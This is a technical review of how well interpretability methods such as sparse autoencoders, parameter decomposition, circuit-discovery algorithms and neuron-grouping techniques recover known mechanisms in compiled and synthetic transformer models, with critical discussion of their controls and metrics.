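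An earlier perfect score is even weaker evidence about what happens under compression. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) applied an SAE method to four Tracr programs without compressing them. The method looks for attention heads whose SAE features differ between inputs that use a circuit and inputs that do not. A Tracr model runs its one program on every input, so every input uses the circuit. O'Neill and Bui therefore created artificial examples of the circuit not being used, by zeroing the parts of each head that the program uses and adding noise to the parts it doesn't. The method then separated the used parts from the unused ones with an AUROC of 1.0 on all four programs. But the artificial examples were made using the same distinction the method had to recover, and O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that the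 task was relatively simple.

Some harder tests use models and data that don't come from a compiler. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 can be active at a time. Each neuron writes a known vector into a 256-dimensional residual stream, so the vectors have to overlap. Nobody chose the model's algorithm, but its units are known, and an SAE with the right dictionary size and number of active features could in principle find all of them.

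The SAE features were not very close to the neurons' true vectors. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true vector and the nearest feature was 0.465, while random directions would score a little under 0.25. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP layer's output from its input, reached 0.709, which is clearly better but still an angle of about 45 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This is the kind of compression Anders hoped for, and the units being compressed are known.

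The transcoder also reconstructed the layer's output more accurately than the SAE, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built from more than 16,000 known features. One type of SAE improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the features themselves. Researchers working on a real model don't know its true features, so they would see only the better reconstruction.

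### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in a network's weights rather than its activations, so it is a natural method to try on circuits that share a layer. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits the weights into components that sum to the original weights and requires that only a few simple components matter for any given input. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) has the same goal but uses smaller components and learns which ones matter for each input.

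*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reports that APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks up to a small error. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) then took one of these networks, which stores 5 features in 2 dimensions, and added a hidden layer. The correct decomposition has 7 parts, one for each feature and one for each hidden dimension, and SPD found them while APD did not.

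These networks are far simpler than a sorting program, and there appears to be no published test of either method on a Tracr model, compressed or not. Even for toy networks, the true mechanism has sometimes been unclear. One network seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, and analyses based on APD and SPD gave different accounts of the mechanisms in its output weights. Later work showed that a side path around the neurons had mixed the inputs into the targets, and that the network was exploiting this mixing rather than computing in superposition.

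*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the side path and changed the training loss. With the usual squared error, the network learned 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and did not learn the rest. The paper instead used the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight. One error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 produce the same loss when squared, but with the fourth power the single large error produces four times the loss of the four small ones combined. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well.

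The network gives each function a codeword of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one function's activations onto another's codeword of the same length, the second function's output was the strongest every time. So the variable is identified by a combination of neurons, and any grouping that assigned each neuron to a single function would be wrong about all 50 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on the network because its algorithm is known, though a few details of its weights remain unexplained.

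## Do circuit-finding methods find the known circuits?

A grouping method usually starts from a circuit found by another method, so it inherits that method's mistakes. In `sort_unique`, the first attention layer and the first MLP layer together compute each token's target position. If the circuit-finding method misses that attention layer, no grouping of the remaining components can be correct. An extra component does less harm, because the grouping method can put it in its own group. It therefore makes sense to check how much of a known circuit circuit-finding methods recover before testing how well its parts can be grouped.

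### How the methods choose edges

In these tests, researchers give the model a clean prompt and a corrupted one, which is similar but has a different correct answer. They remove an edge by resampling it, which means replacing its value from the clean prompt with its value from the corrupted one. The main methods differ in how they decide which edges to remove.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the search procedure by Conmy and colleagues, tries edges one at a time. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes its rule, which uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. ACDC removes an edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if this raises the average divergence from the full model $M$ by less than a chosen threshold $\tau$:

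$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M\,\|\,p_{C\setminus e})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M\,\|\,p_C)<\tau.$$

Each test needs another run of the model, and its result depends on which edges have already gone, so ACDC is slow.

Subnetwork probing gives every component a gate between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) and adjusts all the gates together by gradient descent. The loss penalises changes in the model's behaviour and the number of components kept. A later version puts the gates on the edges between components, as does Edge Pruning (*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, 2024).

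Edge attribution patching (EAP), from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates the effect of removing each edge without actually removing it. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$s(u\to v)=(x_u-x_u')^\top\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}},$$

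where $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are $u$'s values on the clean and corrupted prompts and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of performance on the task. The gradient on the right is the rate at which $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a small change in $v$'s input. Two forward passes through the model, one for each prompt, and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

The estimate can be badly wrong when a large change has a different effect from a small one. Suppose an edge carries 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the rest of the model outputs whatever the edge carries, up to a maximum of 1. Removing the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0. But at 3, a small change has no effect, so the gradient is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

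EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at $m$ points on the way from the corrupted value to the clean one:

$$s_{\mathrm{IG}}(u\to v)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(x_u-x_u')^\top g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient at the $k$th point. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that. The average is about 1/3, and multiplying by the difference of 3 gives the correct score of about 1.

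Compiled models have many such flat regions. In `sort_unique`, the second attention layer puts nearly all its weight on one token, and a slight change in `target_pos` doesn't move that weight. Plain EAP would therefore give a near-zero score to the edge that carries `target_pos`, although removing that edge scrambles the output.

EAP can also overestimate an edge's effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* suggests using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. The combination worked better than EAP alone on a task of completing Python documentation.

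### Early scores on known circuits

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing on two Tracr programs and several circuits that people had worked out by hand in trained models. The two methods did about equally well. Subnetwork probing selects components and ACDC selects edges, so the team scored the results by component and by edge, and the results were broadly similar.

Two small programs are too few to show which method is better, and the hand-made circuits used as a reference may be wrong or incomplete. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* points out that errors in these circuits add noise to any score. The circuits available to test Edge Pruning listed components but not the edges between them, so *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* counts a component as found if the method kept any edge touching it. By this measure, Edge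 Pruning did slightly better than ACDC on one task and slightly worse on another.

Gupta and colleagues then ran five methods on InterpBench's original 16 models, which have complete labels, and scored each method's ranking of the edges by AUROC. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004). The effect size was 0.742, so a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time.

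Plain EAP did poorly, perhaps because gradients in these models are unusually small. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is just as good on these tasks. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because 16 models may be too few to detect a modest difference. The overall pattern also had exceptions, such as one model on which every method except plain EAP beat ACDC.

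*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts wrong edges instead of scoring a ranking. Its method, CircuitLasso, fits a sparse regression to the model's activations. CircuitLasso and EAP-IG made the same number of errors on 11 of 16 InterpBench models, and their error counts differed by at most one edge on the other five.

Most of the errors were true edges that the methods missed, which made up about 75% of EAP-IG's errors, 72% of plain EAP's and 81% of CircuitLasso's. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 edges per model, which is a lot for a circuit with only a handful. Missed edges also harm coarse-graining more than extra edges do, because a grouping method can't restore a step that the search has removed.

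### Learning to recognise a circuit

All these methods treat each model as a new problem. Tan and colleagues instead trained a network on models with known circuits, then tested whether it could find the circuits in models outside its training set. They call the method Graph Circuit Learning (GCL).

For each edge, GCL's network gets six vectors. Two are the source component's values on the clean and corrupted prompts, and two are the resulting messages along the edge. The last two are the gradient at the target component and the same gradient mapped back to the source. EAP's score is the difference between the two messages multiplied by the gradient, so the network has the inputs it needs to learn EAP's formula and improve on it.

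GCL can also take account of how edges interact. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the effects of removing two edges separately and $\delta_{12}$ the effect of removing both. Their interaction is

$$I=\delta_{12}-\delta_1-\delta_2.$$

For example, suppose a component outputs 1 if either of two incoming edges carries a 1, and on the clean prompt both do. Removing either edge alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The interaction is therefore −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. A method that tests each edge separately on the full model would score both as useless. ACDC would remove the first edge it tested and keep the second, so it would return half of the mechanism. Tan and colleagues show that for small changes the interaction depends mainly on second derivatives, which plain EAP leaves out. GCL uses a graph neural network, which passes information between connected edges, so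 one edge's score can depend on another's.

The team trained GCL on 25 models and tested it on 16 others. They put related models in the same set, so no test model shared a program template or circuit with a training model. Some test models were also much larger, with up to 1,520 edges, compared with at most 262 in training.

GCL's median AUROC on the test models was 0.946, and 0.926 when edges could not exchange information. This is good evidence that some signs of a circuit carry over between models, at least among small models trained the same way. But EAP-IG, which needs no labelled examples, had the highest median.

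Those AUROC figures use circuits of ten fixed sizes. Tan and colleagues also calculated AUROC over all thresholds, and checked what happens when a method may keep no more edges than the true circuit has. Precision is the share of kept edges that are true, and recall is the share of true edges that the method keeps. The table gives medians over the 16 test models:

| Method | AUROC, all thresholds | Precision at true size | Recall at true size |
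|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

(The AUROC for GCL in this table comes from a different version of its network, which the team's selection procedure chose for this score.)

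Even with an AUROC of 0.98, a circuit of the right size from any of these methods typically contains less than 60% of the true edges. The median circuit has only 5.7% of its model's edges, so a few highly ranked false edges can push out true ones. Some of the apparent errors may also be faults in the labels, since replacing the outputs of all the supposedly idle components with their averages at once damages several InterpBench models.

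Recall is much higher when a method keeps more edges than the true circuit has. When EAP-IG keeps 10% of a model's edges, its median recall is 1, but its median precision falls to 0.289. For coarse-graining, high recall may matter more than high precision, as long as a later step can identify the idle parts.

Plain EAP does far better here than it did in 2024. The test models are different, but Tan and colleagues don't explain the improvement, so it is too early to rank EAP firmly above or below the other methods.

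Their results also show that a method that better preserves behaviour doesn't always find more of the true edges. Averaged across circuit sizes, subnetwork probing on edges fell 0.047 short of perfect faithfulness, compared with 0.168 for EAP, but at the true circuit size it found fewer of the true edges than EAP did.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Nobody has labels for the circuits in an ordinary language model, so researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits with the same number of edges is also the better one.

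They define the faithfulness of a circuit $S$ under an ablation $a$ as the negative of its average KL divergence from the full model,

$$F_a(S)=-\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M\,\|\,p_{S,a})\big],$$

so higher is better. They then measure behaviour, $Q(S)$, on separate prompts. For most tasks, this is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes, when everything outside the circuit takes its values from other prompts. Faithfulness misranks two circuits if one has the higher $Q$ and the other has the higher $F_a$.

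Some misranking is inevitable because the two measures capture different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. One circuit gives 95% and 5%, and another gives 48% and 52%. The first keeps the model's top answer but has a divergence of 0.69, while the second changes the top answer but has a divergence of only 0.01. The second circuit therefore ranks higher on faithfulness and the first ranks higher on $Q$, and it isn't obvious that the $Q$ ranking is right. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer, so the size of the losses matters as well as their number.

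**Circuits made by editing.** In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits without a search method, by removing some parts of a reference circuit and adding the same number from outside it. They replaced between one part and 75% of the circuit, and made up to 30 random versions at each level. The references were the known circuits of ten InterpBench models and four circuits that people had worked out in trained language models, three in GPT-2 Small and one in a small attention-only model.

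The team first had to convert InterpBench's circuits into sets of edges, because the benchmark's own evaluation keeps or removes whole components. Copying only the edges in the published circuit left out some of what those components contribute, so the team kept every outgoing edge of every component in the circuit and checked that the converted circuit gave the same answers as the original. In one model, this turned 30 edges into 587. About 95% of those 587 edges are not in the published circuit, so a random swap will usually remove one of them rather than a step of the algorithm.

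The table gives the range across tasks in the share of pairs of edited circuits that faithfulness misranked:

| Ablation used to measure faithfulness | Ten InterpBench tasks | Four language-model tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.7% to 16.3% | 4.4% to 7.8% |
| Mean | 1.1% to 21.6% | 6.2% to 24.7% |
| Zero | 8.4% to 70.2% | 18.6% to 53.4% |

When Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness by differences in the model's raw scores or probabilities instead of KL divergence, misranking under resampling rose slightly.

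With resampling, serious failures are rare. The circuit with the better faithfulness score was at least 5 percentage points worse in about 0.7% of all pairs, both for InterpBench and for the language models. Faithfulness scores also ranked the known InterpBench circuits correctly against their edited versions in all but 50 of 1,769 pairs, and in those 50 the difference was always less than 5 points.

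Zero ablation is much worse. It misranked 539 of the same 1,769 pairs, and in 364 of those it favoured a circuit that was at least 5 points worse. In one task, the circuits it wrongly favoured were on average 61 points worse than the known circuit. Zero ablation probably does worse because it removes the constants that components outside an InterpBench circuit can contribute. The 70% figure is a strong reason not to choose circuits by zero ablation, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness measured in other ways.

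**Circuits made by search.** Geng and colleagues then ran four methods 30 times on each task, with different random seeds, and had each return a circuit of the reference's size. With resampling, faithfulness misranked these shares of the pairs produced by the same method:

| Method | Four language-model tasks | Ten InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |
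| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 13.2% | 16.2% |

The rates for language models are higher than in the editing experiment, probably because many of these circuits are almost equally good. The median loss was 0.67 points. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, this loss is two answers in 300. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when counting misrankings, so many of the misrankings could be sampling noise. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more.

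On the Python documentation task, the published hand-made reference circuit agreed with the full model only 34% of the time, and three of the four methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average. Low overlap with that reference would therefore be weak evidence against a new circuit.

Geng and colleagues think that much of the misranking comes from what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. One circuit may then score better than another only because the replacement values disrupt it less.

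To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the search experiment. The two circuits in each pair had to differ by at least 0.5 points and be misranked on two separate sets of prompts. The researchers left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the ablated connections to their full-model values on the same prompt. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of connections to find one that corrected the ranking on the first set of prompts, then checked it on the second.

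This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

The result shows that the rankings depend on the values supplied from outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the mistakes, because the team made 50 attempts per pair and ran no matched random controls, so some rankings could have reversed just because they were fragile. The most useful control would be applying the same procedure to pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If it overturned those rankings just as often, the 96 reversals would show only that close rankings are easy to change. Restored connections can also supply information that the circuit doesn't compute itself, so Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnostic, not as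 a new way to score circuits.

$Q$ has a deeper problem, because it is also measured under an intervention. Researchers can't run a circuit alone without substituting values for the missing parts, so $Q$ is open to the same distortion as the score it is meant to check. It also measures behaviour, not mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. With InterpBench, researchers can test more directly by counting how many of the listed true edges each candidate keeps and checking whether faithfulness rises with that number.

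Even agreement between two circuits depends on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They wrote the rules that generate the proofs, but the models learned their own algorithms. Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero, and the two lists overlapped heavily. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties in a fixed order. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random, and was sometimes close to chance when they compared groups of connections instead of heads. A method that groups the heads on such a list could therefore start with different heads depending only on how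 the software broke ties.

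## Can grouping methods find the variables without being told the algorithm?

No one appears to have published a test of a grouping method, which sorts a circuit's parts into variables, on a Tracr or InterpBench model. Researchers have used these models to check methods that locate a circuit, label its parts or compare whole networks. The evidence on grouping without being told the algorithm comes from other constructed systems, mainly simulated causal graphs, small networks trained on an arithmetic task, and transformers trained on data from a known random process. Most of these tests give the method information that nobody would have about a real model, such as how many variables to look for.

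### The nearest tests on known programs

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, come closest. They gave language model agents the circuits of 84 InterpBench models, along with a few example inputs and outputs, but not the programs. For each component, the agent inspects the activations, proposes a role and tests it with an intervention, with up to three attempts. It then chooses one of five tags. In `frac_prevs`, for example, the MLP layer that computes `is_x` is an "indicator" and the head that averages it is an "aggregator".

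The best agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tagged 79% of the 163 components correctly. Always guessing the most common tag, "mapper", would get 44%. The circuits contain 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads. The counts for three of the tags add up to 120 and those for the other two add up to 43, so each tag probably applies to only one type of component. If so, a stronger baseline is to call every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator, which would get 64% without looking inside the model. The weakest agent got 67%, and the other three got 74% to 79%. The agents' written descriptions of the components were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

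Even perfect tags would not give the right groups. In `sort_unique`, the first attention layer and the first MLP layer compute `target_pos` together, but they would get different tags if tags follow component type. InterpBench also leaves little to group, because its circuits have an average of 1.94 components, and with two components a method can only decide whether to group them.

Other tests on compiled models are less closely related to grouping. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) presents a method that learns which individual neurons to keep. In tests on four Tracr programs, it recovered every neuron in the compiled model for three. The fourth program was only 42% accurate once compiled, and the method reproduced that accuracy. This is good evidence that the method finds the right neurons, but the method doesn't sort them into variables. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* compares the correct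 pair of directions in a Tracr model with every incorrect pair of labelled directions and 500 random pairs. A grouping method would first have to find the correct pair. Sun and Toneva's measure can tell sorting programs from counting programs without being given either, but it compares whole models.

Several methods group components or features in ordinary language models, where there is no program to compare the groups with. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) clusters attention heads and uses an adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters agree with reference labels. The labels come from a classifier that sorts heads by which tokens they attend to, so a high score wouldn't show that the clusters match the steps of an algorithm. The paper also chooses between 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 clusters by keeping the number that scores best against those labels. This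 is reasonable for picking a cluster to examine further, as the paper does, but the resulting index overstates how well the method would recover the groups without labels.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) requires a language model to assign every component to a cluster based on its apparent function. As Khan and colleagues point out, this work exposed the risk that the agent simply remembers the answer when the reference is a published circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares its supernodes with random groups because it found no standard clustering method to use as a baseline, while Arora and colleagues judge their groups by criteria such as how similar the members are.

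### Finding groups from connections

The most developed proposal for grouping neurons without being told the algorithm is by Saulus and colleagues. It groups neurons by what they influence and what influences them, and a neuron can belong to several groups.

They assume that neurons affect each other only through a small number of hidden variables, called factors. A factor's parents are the neurons that feed into it, and its children are the neurons it feeds. Let $Q_{ik}$ be 1 if neuron $i$ feeds factor $k$, and let $R_{jk}$ be 1 if factor $k$ feeds neuron $j$. Neuron $i$ then influences neuron $j$ if at least one factor connects them:

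$$A_{ij}=\bigvee_{k=1}^{m}\left(Q_{ik}\wedge R_{jk}\right).$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\bigvee$ means "or" over all $m$ factors, and $A$ is the graph between neurons. This is a Boolean matrix product, written $A=Q\diamond R^\top$. It works like ordinary matrix multiplication except that 1 + 1 = 1, because two routes between the same neurons still make one connection. The problem is to recover $Q$ and $R$ from $A$.

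Suppose factor 1 has parents 1 and 2 and children 4 and 5, while factor 2 has parents 2 and 3 and children 5 and 6. Neurons 2 and 5 belong to both factors. Someone who sees only the connections between neurons has this table:

| From | To 4 | To 5 | To 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A row is minimal if it has at least one 1 and its 1s don't strictly include those of another nonzero row. Row 2 isn't minimal because it has all the 1s in row 1 and one more. Rows 1 and 3 are minimal and give the children of the two factors, {4, 5} and {5, 6}. The same rule applies to columns. Column 5 includes the 1s of both other columns, so the minimal columns are 4 and 6, which give the parents, {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

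The last step is to match parents with children. Neuron 1 influences neuron 4 but not neuron 6, so the children in row 1 go with the parents in column 4. The other two sets go together for the same reason. This recovers both factors, including the two neurons they share. A method that had to put each neuron in exactly one group could not have placed the shared neurons in both factors.

The example works because neurons 1 and 3 each feed only one factor, so each neuron's row shows only that factor's children. Saulus and colleagues call such neurons in-anchors. Neurons 4 and 6 are out-anchors because each receives input from only one factor. Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor has at least one in-anchor and one out-anchor, then $A$ determines $Q$ and $R$ uniquely, apart from the numbering of the factors.

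Without anchors, the same graph can have several explanations. Suppose neuron 1 influences neurons 3 and 4, and neuron 2 influences only neuron 4. One explanation is that factor 1 connects neuron 1 to neurons 3 and 4, while factor 2 connects neuron 2 to neuron 4. Another is that factor 1 connects neuron 1 to neuron 3, while factor 2 connects neurons 1 and 2 to neuron 4. Both give the same connections between neurons, so more data about those connections can't show which is right.

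It is not known how often real networks have anchors. Saulus and colleagues think it plausible that some neurons in a large network contribute to only one concept, even if most contribute to many. Their condition is also weaker than the usual one in causal abstraction, which puts each neuron in at most one group and so makes every grouped neuron an anchor. But their condition would probably fail in a network that relies heavily on superposition. In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, for example, every neuron serves several functions, so none could be an anchor.

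Saulus and colleagues also prove that if the factors are correct, the simplified graph between factors is a causal abstraction of the neurons. It predicts what happens when someone fixes any neuron at a chosen value, which makes it more useful than a list of similar neurons. In the example, fixing neuron 2 changes the inputs to both factors, and the simplified model has to change both too.

### Learning the graph as well

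In practice, the method has to learn which influences matter at the same time as it learns the factors, because it doesn't start with a clean table of connections. In an ordinary MLP, every neuron has a weight to every neuron in the next layer, so a table marking which weights are nonzero would be all 1s and show just one factor per layer.

Saulus and colleagues do this by training a model that computes each factor from its parents and predicts each neuron's value from the factors that feed it. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded activations, provided that there are no loops, every factor has both kinds of anchor, and the number of connections stays below a limit. For a neural network, they also require all of a factor's parents to be in earlier layers than all of its children.

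Even a perfect graph leaves the factors' values partly undetermined. A network could store target positions 1, 2 and 3 as 5, 1 and 9 and work equally well, as long as later neurons decoded them correctly. The correlation between these two codes is only 0.5, although each determines the other exactly. Saulus and colleagues prove that only the scale and offset remain undetermined if each factor is a linear function of its parents and has an out-anchor. They prove similar results for children that are linear functions of the factors. If both steps are nonlinear, a method can find the right variable even though its estimate has a low correlation with the true values.

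They tested the method on simulated systems with 16, 64 or 128 variables and 3, 6 or 8 factors. For each set-up, they generated five graphs and trained 60 models per graph with different settings and random seeds. They kept the model that best predicted held-out data while meeting the constraints. This choice doesn't use the true factors, so a researcher could do the same with a system whose factors are unknown.

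Across 13 set-ups in which at least one of the two steps was linear, the average mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.83. Changing the number of variables or factors, or adding noise, made little difference. When both steps were nonlinear, the average fell to 0.63. A dependence measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave higher scores in that case, 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64, so much of the drop probably comes from the ambiguity in the values.

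An MCC of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds, because randomly rotated factors score about 0.6 to 0.7. Saulus and colleagues report this control for six set-ups, in which their method scored between 0.73 and 0.93. The best case, with 64 variables and 6 factors, scored 0.93 against 0.69 for the control, which is clear evidence that the method separated the factors. The worst, with 16 variables and 3 factors, scored 0.73 against 0.68. This is very little evidence of separation, because scores in that set-up varied between graphs by more than the gap between the method and the control.

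The simulations also favour the method, since every simulated graph has anchors. They show that the method can often find the factors when its main assumption holds, but not how it behaves when some factors have no anchor, which seems likely in a trained network.

### Divisibility by six

Saulus and colleagues then applied the method to networks that had learned their own algorithm. They trained five MLPs, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, to decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3, then combine the two answers. They recorded the activations of each network's 96 hidden neurons on new numbers and set the method to find three factors.

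The expected concepts were divisibility by 2, 3 and 6, with the sum of the digits as an alternative to divisibility by 3. The controls were concepts that don't help with the task, such as divisibility by 5, 7 or 11. On the nonlinear dependence measure, the factors scored 0.72 against the expected concepts and 0.07 against the controls. The corresponding scores on ordinary correlation were 0.41 and 0.03.

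The gap between 0.72 and 0.07 is large, but a method that found no intermediate steps would produce a large gap too. Suppose all three factors held only the network's final answer, whether the number is divisible by 6. On evenly sampled numbers, the correlation between that answer and divisibility by 3 is

$$\frac{\frac16-\frac13\cdot\frac16}{\sqrt{\frac13\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac16\cdot\frac56}}\approx 0.63.$$

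The same calculation gives about 0.45 for divisibility by 2 and 1 for divisibility by 6. The average is 0.69, while the correlation with divisibility by 5, 7 or 11 is almost exactly 0. Three copies of the output would therefore score higher than the measured correlation of 0.41 and easily pass the control test. The controls rule out a method that matches anything it is compared with, but they don't test whether the method has found the algorithm's steps.

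The results for individual concepts are more informative. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, well above the 0.45 that the final answer alone would give. This is fairly good evidence that the networks compute whether the number is even and that the method found this computation. For divisibility by 3, the score on the nonlinear measure was only 0.32, lower than the final answer alone would give, so there is little sign that the method found a check for 3.

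The networks may not have contained a check for divisibility by 3. Saulus and colleagues point out that the networks could use a shortcut that works only up to one million, in which case a low score would be correct. A compiled model would solve this problem. If someone wrote the same test as a program and compiled it, the check would be known to exist, so a low score for divisibility by 3 would be a failure of the method. Saulus and colleagues also did not test whether changing a factor's value changes the network's answer as expected, and left that for future work.

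### The number of variables

The theory behind this method requires the true number of factors, and Saulus and colleagues don't know what happens when the number is wrong. They knew the number in the simulations, and they asked for three factors for divisibility because they had three concepts in mind.

In principle, the number of factors can be read from the graph. If every factor has its anchors, it equals the number of different minimal rows, which is two in the worked example. But the method learns the graph through the factors, so someone has to fix their number before there is a graph to inspect. With one factor in that example, the method could at best connect neurons 1, 2 and 3 to neurons 4, 5 and 6, which wrongly implies that neuron 1 influences neuron 6. With three, it would have to search for a variable that doesn't exist.

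One could try several numbers of groups and keep the one that gives the best predictions of held-out activations. This might work, but it would need testing on systems whose algorithm is known, and the number that gives the best predictions might not be the number of variables in the algorithm.

Even for a compiled model, the right number of factors depends on the level of detail. A method whose factors are single numbers could correctly describe the one-hot `target_pos` of a three-number list as either one factor with three values or three factors that are each on or off.

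### Clustering activations into states

Another way to look for a variable is to cluster the activations. If a network stores a variable that takes four values, its activations might form four clusters. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests this on transformers trained on data with four known hidden states.

The data come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between states nobody can observe. At each step, the current state produces one of six visible symbols, and a fixed table of probabilities determines the next state. From state 1, for example, the process has a 70% chance of staying, a 20% chance of moving to state 2 and a 10% chance of moving to state 3. The main experiments all use the same table but vary how much the symbols reveal about the state. State 1 produces its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy data, 45% in the medium data and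 24% in the hard data.

For each level of difficulty, Abdullah X trained five transformers with two layers to predict the next symbol. All 15 came very close to the best possible predictions. The test then has four steps:

1. Record the activations at one layer and sort them into four clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point in the cluster with the nearest centre.
2. Use the true states on part of the data to decide which cluster corresponds to which state.
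3. On new sequences, replace each activation with its cluster's label and count how often each label follows each other label.
4. Compare these frequencies with the true table.

The error is the KL divergence between each row of the true table $T$ and the matching row of the recovered table $\widehat T$, averaged over the four rows:

$$\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}T_{ij}\ln\frac{T_{ij}}{\widehat T_{ij}}.$$

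For example, if the method recovered state 1's row as 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% instead of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, the error for that row would be 0.15. A table that made all four states equally likely at every step would have an average error of 0.37, so a result near that value means the method recovered nothing useful.

The most important control applies the same procedure to a transformer with the same architecture and no training. Abdullah X added it in a later version of the paper, and it changes the conclusion:

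| Data | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

The easy result beats shuffled and random labels, but it is only about 0.006 better than the result from an untrained network, which is well within the variation between runs (p = 0.32). The untrained network achieves about 98% of the reduction in error relative to random labels. The clusters therefore recover the process that generated the data, but they aren't evidence that the network learned four states.

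The likely reason is that even an untrained transformer carries information about its input. The residual stream starts as an encoding of the current symbol, and random layers don't erase it. In the easy data the symbol usually identifies the state, so clustering the activations is close to clustering the symbols. Abdullah X also clustered the last four symbols without a network and got a much worse error of 1.03, so not every summary of the input works. Clustering only the current symbol would be a better test of this explanation.

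The evidence that training matters is strongest on the medium data, where training lowered the error in all five runs, by 0.049 on average (p = 0.0086). But the untrained network still accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement over random labels. On the hard data, the method recovered nothing from either the trained or the untrained network.

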